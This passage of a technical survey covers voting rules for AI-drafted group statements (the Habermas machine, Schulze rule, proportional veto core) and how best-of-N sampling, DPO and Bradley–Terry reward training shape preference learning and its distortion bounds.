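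Overall, the imitations chose the target option far more often than people did. This could hide an attraction effect by leaving less room for it to show, but it would not reverse a compromise effect. Another explanation is that models reproduce effects they have read about. Peng and colleagues wrote new product descriptions that could not have been in the training data. In a separate experiment, they used the original wording of a well-known study in which people are more likely to be organ donors if that is the default. The imitations showed a strong default effect, but the actual participants did not. With a reworded question about green energy, the people showed the effect and the imitations did not.

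The Jev results are inconclusive because a similar label is not necessarily worse, and the portfolio test used an asset that was worse than both of the others. People's choices can also depend on which other options are available, even without a designed decoy. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) found that people violated IIA as much in randomly generated questions about similarity as in questions designed to produce a violation.

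The direction of the shift varies, so no standard correction will work for every judge. A developer can test a particular judge on whole answers with the design used in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). The judge evaluates answers A and B alongside C, then alongside D, with A and B in the same order. The developer counts how often the preference between A and B reverses. Some reversals will be random, so the developer also needs to repeat identical sets and subtract the reversal rate found there.

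## A group statement chosen from sixteen drafts: the Habermas machine

Unlike a computer program or a chat reply, a group statement has to represent people who may disagree about which draft is best, so the selector also needs a rule for combining their rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built such a system at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

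### From five opinions to one statement

Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A 70-billion-parameter language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, based on that member's opinion.
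4. A voting method called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps one draft.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system drafts revised statements in light of the critiques and repeats the selection.
7. The members choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

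*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that members rank four winners. Each round of voting therefore draws on 64 drafts, of which members read four. Their rankings can correct errors in the predicted rankings, but only among those four.

The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters, and Tessler and colleagues trained it on earlier participants' rankings using the Bradley–Terry model. It predicts a separate ranking for each member, whereas most reward models merge many people's preferences into one score. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, reports that the reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose model that lacked this training, and that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did more than any other component to win members' approval. But the developers prevented only exact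 duplicates and did nothing else to make the drafts diverse, and the election cannot select a compromise that the language model never drafts.

### How the Schulze rule works

The Schulze rule compares every pair of statements. Suppose that seven people rank three statements:

- Three people prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two people prefer B to C and C to A.
- Two people prefer C to A and A to B.

A beats B by 5 votes to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. Every statement loses to one of the others, so the rule also counts indirect wins. The strength of a chain of wins is the smallest number of votes for the winner at any step. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A's direct win over B has a strength of 5, while the only chain from B to A goes through C and has a strength of 4, so A also ranks above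 B and wins. A statement that beats all the others directly always wins, because no chain leads back to it.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that is independent of clones, so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. Suppose three members of a five-person group want a compromise and two want a hard line. The model drafts one hard-line statement and three versions of the compromise, and each supporter of the compromise prefers a different version. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, the hard-line statement wins with two votes, since each version of the compromise gets only one. Under the Schulze rule, every version of the compromise beats the hard-line statement by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

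### Results with people

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to write group statements. These mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators' statements. Length affected people's judgements, but members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for it. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in whether the two sets of statements included the minority's view.

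The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised winner to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a statement just because they worked on it, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked those statements higher than the others.

The discussions also left groups less divided. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But views also converged in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

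To check whether the statements favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each text on a scale from agreement to disagreement. They then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds with an initial disagreement, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

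The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who discussed nine questions over three weeks. There was some evidence that opinions on five of the questions shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. These sessions had no expert testimony, and the machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a false claim. All the experiments used small groups in the UK, so the suggestion that the method could serve hundreds of people at once is untested.

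### What a minority can block

Chooi and colleagues object that the minority's weight of 0.29 or 0.36 is an average, so it guarantees nothing to any particular minority. If three members of a group of five share a first choice, the Schulze rule always selects it, even if the other two rank it last. They propose using the proportional veto core instead, a standard the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

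*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) illustrates the problem with 100 people and three options. Sixty people prefer a to b and b to c, and forty prefer b to c and c to a. The Schulze rule picks a. Ianovski and Kondratev consider this a reasonable way to choose a president, who needs majority support to govern, but a poor way to settle an armed dispute, because 40% of the people rank a last.

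The veto core lets each coalition of voters rule out a share of the options in proportion to its size. With n voters and m options, a coalition T blocks option x if there is a set S of options that every member of T prefers to x, and

|S|/m > 1 − |T|/n

The core consists of the options that no coalition can block. In the example, the forty people prefer both b and c to a. Those two are 67% of the options, more than the required 60%, so the forty block a. All 100 people prefer b to c, so they block c. The sixty prefer only a to b, and a is 33% of the options, less than the 40% they would need to block b. The core therefore contains only b.

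Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. He also proved that giving coalitions any more power could leave it empty (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*).

A short list gives small minorities little protection. In a group of five, one member can block up to three statements out of 16 but none out of four, and two members can block up to six out of 16 but only one out of four. So even a rule that always chose from the core could pick one member's least favorite of the four finalists.

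### A veto core for unlimited statements

A language model can write far more statements than anyone could list. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a set of statements by μ(S), the probability that a single draw from the generator belongs to S. A coalition T now blocks statement x if every member prefers every statement in S to x, and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε

The ε-proportional veto core is the set of statements that no coalition can block. If ε is zero, a coalition of 30% of the people can block a statement when there is a set of statements that every member prefers to it, and the model has a more than 70% chance of writing a statement from that set. Every member therefore ranks the blocked statement in the worst 30% of what the model writes. If ε is 0.1, the chance must be more than 80%.

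A statement's critical ε is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block the statement, so a lower value means better common ground. Some tolerance is necessary because the core can be empty when ε is zero. For instance, if the model can always write a statement that everyone prefers to the last one, the coalition of all voters can block every statement.

For any ε above zero, the statements in the core have a combined probability of at least ε. Suppose the n voters take turns striking out the remaining statements they like least, with each voter removing a total probability of (1 − ε)/n. The statements left have a total probability of ε. Now suppose that ε = 0.1 and that a coalition of 30% of the voters can block statement x. The statements outside the coalition's preferred set S, including x, hold less than 20% of the probability. As long as x remains, the coalition's members strike out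 only x or statements they like even less, all of which are outside S. Together they must strike out 27%, which is more than those statements hold, so x must be struck out. Every statement left is therefore in the core.

N independent drafts then include at least one member of the core with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is the coverage formula with ε in place of p.

| Drafts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
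|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 4% |
| 16 | 81% | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 96% | 47% |

These are minimum values, and most generators should do better. At ε = 0.1, sixteen drafts usually include an acceptable statement, and the 64 drafts behind the four finalists almost always do, although an acceptable draft may still lose the vote.

Identifying a statement in the core takes more draws than producing one. Suppose the generator writes statement A 61% of the time and B 39% of the time, and half of the voters prefer each. With ε = 0.1, A's supporters can block B because A's 61% share of draws exceeds the required 60%, but B's supporters cannot block A. If the generator wrote B 61% of the time instead, only B would be in the core. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, so the selector has to draw enough statements to learn which is more common. Chooi and colleagues use a similar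 example to prove that the required number of draws grows in proportion to 1/ε². The number of questions to voters must grow at the same rate, because a nearly even split among voters can also lean either way.

Their own method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. It draws a set of statements, asks a random voter which one is worst, removes it, and repeats with another random voter until one statement is left. The number of draws needed for the guarantee does not depend on the size of the population, but with ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives nearly 10,800 statements and almost as many questions. The first voter would have to find the worst of them all, so a practical system would need a model to predict the voters' answers.

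### Should repeated statements count?

Chooi and colleagues give an example where independence of clones leads to a bad result. A model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. In the example, 51% of voters prefer the insult, the other 49% prefer any neutral statement, and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable. The Schulze rule, which is clone-proof, treats the 99 neutral statements as one option and chooses the insult by 51% to 49%.

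In the veto core, the 99 statements count separately. With ε = 0, any coalition of more than 1% that prefers all 99 to the insult can block it. The 51% cannot block the neutral statements, because they would need to prefer a set with more than 49% of the probability, and the insult has only 1%.

This example is a stronger argument against majority rule than against clone-proof voting. Plurality voting, which is not clone-proof, would also choose the insult because 51% of voters rank it first. To protect the minority, a rule must count the repeated statements and let the minority use them to block the insult.

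A language model can easily repeat itself, which is the argument for clone-proof voting. If ten of sixteen drafts express the same idea in different words, that idea should not have ten times as much influence. The veto core does give it more influence, because people who prefer those drafts can more easily block the others. Anyone able to add copies of a statement could exploit this.

Chooi and colleagues reply that frequency is informative, since a statement the model seldom writes is likely to be a fringe view. They also argue that clone-proof rules offer limited protection, because the guarantee applies only when every voter treats the copies alike, and real paraphrases seldom meet that condition. They cite an election in which the Schulze rule fails to treat near-copies as clones.

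### The generator as a yardstick

In this example, the veto core protects the minority only because the model writes so many neutral statements. Suppose the same people used a model that writes the insult 60% of the time. The 51% could then block every neutral statement, because 60% exceeds the 49% they need. The 49% could no longer block the insult, because they need more than 51% of the probability and the neutral statements hold only 40%. Whoever chooses the model and its prompt can therefore change which statements count as common ground, even if no voter changes their mind.

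Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the generator must be broadly acceptable to the voters, and they discuss several ways to choose one:

- **A neutral model.** Developers could train a model for the purpose or use a base model, which has not yet had the training that makes it an assistant. Base models appear to be more politically moderate, but people may disagree about what is neutral.
- **A model that writes as a random voter.** This ties the generator to the population. But if each voter's statement matched their preference in the example, 51% of the statements would be insults, and with ε = 0 the majority could again block the neutral ones.
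- **Weights based on how much voters value each statement.** This gives popular statements more protection, but it requires people to say how much they like a statement as well as how they rank it.

Giving every possible statement the same weight does not solve the problem either. Suppose the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, and 99 voters like only 0 while one voter likes only 1. Under a uniform distribution, 0 and 1 each have a probability of zero, so a rule based on that distribution could ignore the only options anyone wants.

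*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the voting rule as a transparent way to control how much influence different groups have. Under the veto core, the choice of generator has a similar effect, but participants can't inspect it as easily, because estimating how often a model writes each kind of statement requires many samples, while anyone with the ballots can recount a vote.

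The veto core can also select a statement that nobody approves of. Dong and colleagues describe a case where almost all voters approve of almost all the options, but the core contains only one option, which no voter approves of. This can happen when a group of five ranks six statements. Each of the first five statements is a different member's last choice, and the other four members approve of it. Everyone ranks the sixth statement second to last, and nobody approves of it. Each member can block their own last choice, which leaves only the sixth statement.

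One remedy from Dong and colleagues makes an option harder to block if more voters approve of it. A larger tolerance also helps. With ε = 0.05, a single member would have to prefer more than 85% of the statements to block their last choice. They prefer only five of the six, or 83%, so all six statements are in the core. Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing among the statements in the core with a second rule, such as the Borda count, which gives a statement one point each time a voter ranks it above another. In this example, the unacceptable statement's Borda score would be below the average of the other five.

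### Simulations with artificial voters

To compare voting rules, Chooi and colleagues used descriptions of fictional Americans. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini wrote 100 statements from the perspectives of 100 of these people and ranked all the statements as each person would. The researchers then applied each voting rule to only 20 voters and 20 statements, both picked at random, and calculated the critical ε of the chosen statement using all 100 voters and statements. They repeated this 40 times per topic.

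The rules included instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first choices, and Ianovski and Kondratev's veto by consumption. In veto by consumption, every statement starts with the same capacity, and each voter uses up that of their least favourite remaining statement at a constant rate. The last statement left wins. In the example with 100 people, the sixty start by using up c and the forty start with a. When c is gone, one third of a remains and the sixty move on to b. Half of b is left when a runs out, so b wins.

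The table shows the average critical ε for three of the topics. In the last two rows, a GPT model wrote a new statement instead of choosing one of the 20.

| Method | Abortion | Policing | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze rule | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0133 | 0.0050 |
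| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0268 | 0.0128 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0103 | 0.0072 |
| Written by a model that saw the 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0025 | 0.0095 |
| Written by a model that saw only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0045 | 0.0200 |

Veto by consumption had the lowest average critical ε on all six topics. This is unsurprising, because the rule always picks from the veto core of its sample, and critical ε measures how close a statement is to the full core. Plurality was worse than a random choice on every topic.

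The Schulze rule's averages were several times higher than those of veto by consumption, but still small. Its highest average, 0.0108 for abortion, means the strongest objecting coalition exceeded the blocking threshold by about one percentage point. The simulations suggest that the Schulze rule usually comes close to the core, although it can fail badly in cases like the one with the insult.

Chooi and colleagues conclude that model-written statements have a lower critical ε than the choices of many standard rules, including Schulze. Their figures only partly support this. Even with access to the rankings, the model did better than the Schulze rule on abortion and policing but worse on the other four topics.

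Model-written statements did much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, a model that saw only the topic had an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the 20 sampled voters lowered its average to 0.11, while veto by consumption stayed at about 0.001. The researchers had expected the model to do poorly with such a group because it is trained to suit the general population.

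No people took part in these simulations. The same language model wrote the original statements and simulated the voters, so every result depends on its predictions of what a conservative or a progressive would accept. The voting rules ranked in the same order in a separate test on existing preference datasets. That makes the ranking more credible, but it does not show that the differences between the rules would be the same size for real opinions about written statements.

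### Returning several statements

A group that does not have to agree on one text can publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method that summarises many people's opinions in a fixed number of statements and matches each person to one of them. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

Their standard of fairness, balanced justified representation, concerns groups large enough to deserve a statement. If at least 20 people would all rate the same possible statement 7 or higher, the standard requires that at least one of them is matched to a statement they rate 7 or higher. The same must hold for every such group and every rating.

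The method uses two kinds of query. One predicts how highly a person would rate a statement, and the other finds the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied person in a group as satisfied as possible. With r = 20, the method finds such a statement for the whole group of 100 people, matches it to the 20 who like it most, and repeats this with the remaining people.

If the answers to the queries are accurate, this procedure always meets the standard. If a group of 20 people would all rate some statement 7 or higher, all 20 are still available when a round first matches one of them, so that round could have chosen their statement. The statement it does choose must therefore get at least a 7 from each of the 20 people it is matched to, including at least one member of the group.

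Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They collected written opinions from 100 US residents and used a language model to produce five statements. They then asked another 100 residents how well their assigned statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well".

Fish and colleagues' theoretical guarantee depends on finding the best possible statement for a group, which a language model can only approximate. This is harder than the task in Chooi and colleagues' veto core method, which only has to sample statements from a model. Fish and colleagues' prompt also has to describe everyone in the group. They prove that shorter prompts cannot provide the guarantee with a manageable number of queries unless people's preferences follow some regular pattern.

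The two approaches also give minorities different rights. A united 30% of the population is large enough to deserve one statement in a set of five, even one that everyone else rejects. If the group must choose a single statement, the veto core lets the same 30% block the statements they like least, but does not entitle them to one they like.

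## Preference data built from sampled answers

Like the Habermas machine's reward model, the reward models behind chat systems learn from preferences among sampled texts. For each prompt, developers draw N answers from a generator and ask a person, a reward model or an LLM judge to pick the best. That answer becomes the *chosen* answer in a training pair, and the *rejected* answer is either a random one of the other N − 1 or the worst of the set. With N = 2, the pair is an ordinary comparison of the two answers. The size of the candidate set therefore affects what a reward model learns, before anyone uses it to select answers.

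### What training does with a pair

One pair of answers in PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbot replies, is about who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person judging the answers preferred GPT-4's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses this pair to explain reward-model training. The developer replaces a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, then trains the model with the Bradley–Terry loss to score GPT-4's reply above Flan-T5-XXL's.

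The developer can next train the generator to earn higher scores. Because the scores are imperfect, the usual goal is the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original generator. If p(y) is the original probability of answer y and r(y) is its score, the best new probability is

π(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

Soft best-of-N applies the same weights to N sampled answers. Here they apply to everything the generator could write.

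Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on the pairs without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the score gives r(y) = λ · log(π(y)/p(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two scores, so DPO can put the generator's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(λ · log(π(chosen)/p(chosen)) − λ · log(π(rejected)/p(rejected)))

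With λ = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one creates a score gap of only 0.14. For a gap of two points, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow about 485-million-fold. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* reports that DPO's implied scores tend to grow towards infinity, and that the probability of the preferred answers sometimes goes to zero.

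### The scores that best-of-N pairs produce

Pukdee and colleagues worked out what a reward model would learn from unlimited best-of-N pairs, assuming that the chooser never makes a mistake and that no two answers tie. The mathematics is simplest if the developer samples the rejected answer from the generator in a separate draw instead of taking it from the candidate set.

Let q(y) be the probability that best-of-N returns answer y. A pair with y chosen and z rejected has probability q(y) · p(z), and the reverse pair has probability q(z) · p(y). The odds that y is the chosen one are therefore q(y)/p(y) divided by q(z)/p(z). In the Bradley–Terry model, those odds equal exp(r(y) − r(z)), so training gives

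r(y) = log(q(y)/p(y)) + constant

Best-of-N makes better answers relatively more common, so these scores put all answers in their true order, but the gaps between scores depend on N and on how the developer chooses the rejected answer. For long answers that seldom repeat, q(y)/p(y) is N · u^(N−1), where u is the answer's rank in the generator's output, so the score is (N − 1) · ln u plus a constant. If the developer takes the rejected answer from a separate worst-of-N draw, the score is (N − 1) · ln(u/(1 − u)) plus a constant. The table shows the score gaps between answers at different percentiles.

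| N | 90th over 50th, random rejected | 99th over 90th, random rejected | 90th over 50th, worst rejected | 99th over 90th, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.29 | 6.59 | 7.19 |
| 16 | 8.82 | 1.43 | 32.96 | 35.97 |

A gap of 0.59 means that the better answer is the chosen one in 64% of the pairs that contain these two answers. At N = 4 the figure is 85%, and at N = 16 it is 99.99%. The gap and these percentages are the same whether the 90th-percentile answer is much better than the median answer or only slightly better.

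When the rejected answer is chosen at random, scores also differ more among bad answers than among good ones. At N = 16, the median answer scores 24 points above the 10th-percentile answer, but the 99th-percentile answer scores only 1.4 points above the 90th. A developer who uses the reward model for best-of-N mostly needs it to distinguish between very good answers. Rejecting the worst answer instead gives much wider gaps between the top answers.

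Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, but training a generator also uses the gaps between them. Switching from N = 2 to N = 16 multiplies every gap by 15, which affects the trained generator the same way as dividing λ by 15. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a very accurate reward model can be a poor basis for training if its scores for the generator's answers vary too little.

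Real datasets usually take both answers from the same candidate set. A chooser that makes no errors then always ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one, so training can lower the loss indefinitely by widening the gap between their scores. If the scores are bounded, they converge. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting gaps approach those for separately drawn answers as N grows. The mean squared difference is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected answer is picked at random, and it shrinks exponentially when the rejected answer is the worst one. The formulas are therefore least reliable for small N, including the common case of N = 2. Human choosers also make mistakes and disagree, which keeps the gaps finite, but the theory doesn't cover such data.

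### Wide gaps and missing comparisons

A reward model trained on limited data estimates every score with some error. It still ranks two answers correctly if the error in their difference is smaller than the true gap. A larger N tends to widen this gap, which makes the order easier to learn, but it also reduces the variety of the comparisons. Suppose a generator writes five possible answers with equal probability, and the developer draws the rejected answer separately. At N = 2, about 8% of the pairs compare the third-best answer with the fourth-best. At N = 16, only one pair in 14,000 does, because the chosen answer is almost always the best of the five.

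Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity. Two possible reward functions can differ in the score gaps they assign to pairs, and connectivity is the smallest possible ratio of their average difference over the training pairs to their average difference over the test pairs. If it is near zero, two reward functions can agree on almost everything in the training data and still disagree on the test data. The error term in their accuracy bound is proportional to 1/(N² · connectivity). Connectivity can fall exponentially with N, so the error term can eventually grow despite the N² factor. However, their upper limit on connectivity also contains a term that doesn't shrink with N, so the theory doesn't show that connectivity always falls this fast.

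They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are plentiful. In an artificial task where the rejected answers were random and drawn separately, larger N gave higher accuracy on small datasets. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

The researchers then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied requests, and used Skywork-Reward-V2 both to pick the winners and to label the test pairs. A larger N again helped with small datasets, but this time N = 2 never overtook it. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though it required twice as many sampled answers (32,768 against 16,384). Rejecting the worst answer worked better than rejecting a random one when the dataset was small, but the two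 methods worked about equally well when it was large.

N = 16 saves labelling work only if an annotator can pick the best of 16 answers at a glance, which is more plausible for images than for essays. Finding the best answer by knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 winners would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed at N = 2. Pukdee and colleagues state that a tournament can find the best answer with about log₂ N comparisons, or four for 16 answers, but that is the number of rounds.

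Developers can also widen gaps by changing the generator. The gap between answers at ranks u and v is (N − 1) · ln(u/v), so it grows when the generator produces more answers whose quality falls between the two. Suppose a harmful reply is at the 10th percentile and an acceptable one is at the 30th. At N = 4, their gap is 3.3. If the developer adds mediocre replies that move the acceptable one to the 50th percentile and keep the harmful one at the 10th, the gap becomes 4.8.

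Pukdee's team tested this idea by changing how often answers in particular score ranges appeared. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains replies labelled for harmlessness, accuracy improved with more answers around the 15th percentile and dropped substantially with more around the 85th. On GSM8K, accuracy improved with fewer medium-scoring answers. Most generated answers scored about as high as the correct answers in the test, so medium-scoring ones did little to help distinguish right from wrong. The right change therefore depends on the task, and a developer must know which score ranges contain the important comparisons.

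### Near-duplicates and average win rates

So far we have assumed one true order of answers. When people disagree, a single score for each answer has to combine their preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a random comparison answer. This happens because, at the minimum of the loss, the scores imply an average win rate for each answer that equals its observed one.

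An answer's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose 60% of people rank answer A first, the other 40% rank it last, and 75% of all people prefer B to C. The table gives the average win rates if every answer is an equally common opponent and comparing an answer with itself or its copy counts as a tie.

| Answer | A, B and C | With a copy of C | With a copy of C, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
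| A | 56.7% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| B | 55.0% | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| C | 38.3% | 41.3% | 38.3% |

The copy of C gives B another answer that it easily beats, so B overtakes A even though nobody's preferences have changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward learning is sensitive to near-duplicates and proposes using weights to correct this sensitivity.

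An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, adding a copy of C splits its third, so C and the copy get a sixth each. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers, which restores the original order in the last column. In a case study with sampled answers to one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates changed the standard reward model's scores much more than the weighted model's.

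The remedy needs a measure of distance between answers, and its guarantee assumes that people judge nearby answers alike. But people would judge two medical replies very differently if they differed only by one zero in a dose. The weights also discard any information in how often the generator writes an answer, and Chooi and colleagues want to keep that information.

The Borda result requires a separate score for every answer, whereas a real reward model computes every score from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the text can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The model can sometimes reach a lower total loss by fitting the other comparisons better and getting the unanimous one wrong.

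### How much average utility can comparisons lose?

A developer may want the answer with the highest average value to users, but comparisons do not show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour A over B. This could happen if everyone slightly prefers A, with a score gap of 0.4, or if half the people prefer A by 10 points and the other half prefer B by 1.4. The average gap is 0.4 in the first case and 4.3 in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two types of annotator and just two answers, any method of estimating average scores can have an arbitrarily large error.

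Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad the consequences can be. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so the higher β is, the more reliably people choose the answer they value more. A method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve to the average utility of the model the method produces, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the achievable average utility.

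Some distortion is unavoidable. Take β = 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The few people with strong preferences nearly always choose A, while the many with weak ones choose almost at random, and every pair of answers comes out very close to 50–50. With the shares balanced exactly, no method can tell which answer is A, and with many answers it will almost certainly pick another. Yet A has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other answer. In general, if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

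D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Asking each person for more comparisons may help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people in a population.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, D. It estimates how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than fitting scores, and looks for a distribution over answers that no other permitted distribution beats more than half the time. Such a distribution always exists. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the distribution gives each answer a probability of one third. Voting theorists call the same idea a maximal lottery. Exact copies of an answer do not affect the distribution, though near-copies can.

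The proof that its distortion is at most D takes a few lines. Let U(x) be the average utility of x. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ β · (L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y))

where L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The Nash solution wins at least half the time against the permitted distribution with the highest utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when x is the Nash solution and y is that best distribution. It follows that U(best)/U(Nash) is at most L/ℓ, which equals D.

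Reward-based training has weaker guarantees, and in this model DPO produces the same result. The table shows the bounds when the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | With a limit on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Reward-based training and DPO | at most D², and at least about β when β is large | can grow exponentially with β |

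### A reward that depends on the choice of pairs

The exponential result comes from an example with three answers, 10,000 people and β = 10. For 9,998 of the people, A has a utility of 0.1, B has 0 and C has 1. The other two people value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A's average utility is about 0.1, which is 500 times B's. Both nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (0.025% of the time against 0.022%), because the two people who prefer B almost always choose it.

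Now suppose C appears in the data 25,000 times as often as A or B. Nearly every comparison involving A or B is against C, so B gets a higher score than A. This wouldn't matter if the developer could change the model freely, because C has the highest score and utility. But suppose the original model writes A and B about equally often and C with vanishingly small probability. A KL limit of log 2 lets training move almost all the probability to A or to B, but not to C. Reward-based training picks B, and users lose nearly all of the available benefit. Nash learning picks A because it compares A with B directly.

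Gölz and colleagues show that reward-based training has no finite distortion bound, even for a fixed β, if the developer doesn't sample the two answers in a pair independently. They extend this warning to Chatbot Arena, which also fits Bradley–Terry scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top model on its leaderboard could in principle be far less useful on average than one ranked below it.

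The three-answer example depends on people mostly comparing answers that the model almost never writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) replies that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later paper analyses reward-based training with rewards clipped to limit extreme scores. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows in proportion to β · B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the original model. If the two probabilities never differ by more than a factor of ten, B is about 2.3. If they match exactly, distortion is at most proportional to β, which is the best possible rate.

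The two papers' results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over every combination of comparison data and original model, and leave open the case where their distributions match. Oko and colleagues limit the mismatch and clip the rewards. According to the plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, some loss is unavoidable when the distributions differ, but it is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Even when the distributions match, Gölz and colleagues give a lower bound of about β for ordinary reward-based training when β is large, which is twice the factor for Nash learning.

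A developer who samples two answers from the model about to be trained and asks people to compare them meets the matching condition, but one who reuses comparisons of other models' answers may not. It is also unclear whether either paper's bounds cover best-of-N data, because Gölz and colleagues' model fixes each pair before a person judges it, whereas in best-of-16 data the person's choice determines which answer enters the pair.

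### Different answers for different groups

All these bounds concern a model that answers everyone the same way. Suppose half of users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B. Any fixed mixture of the two answers has an average utility of 0.5, but a model that knows each user's type can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to models that can see which groups a user belongs to.

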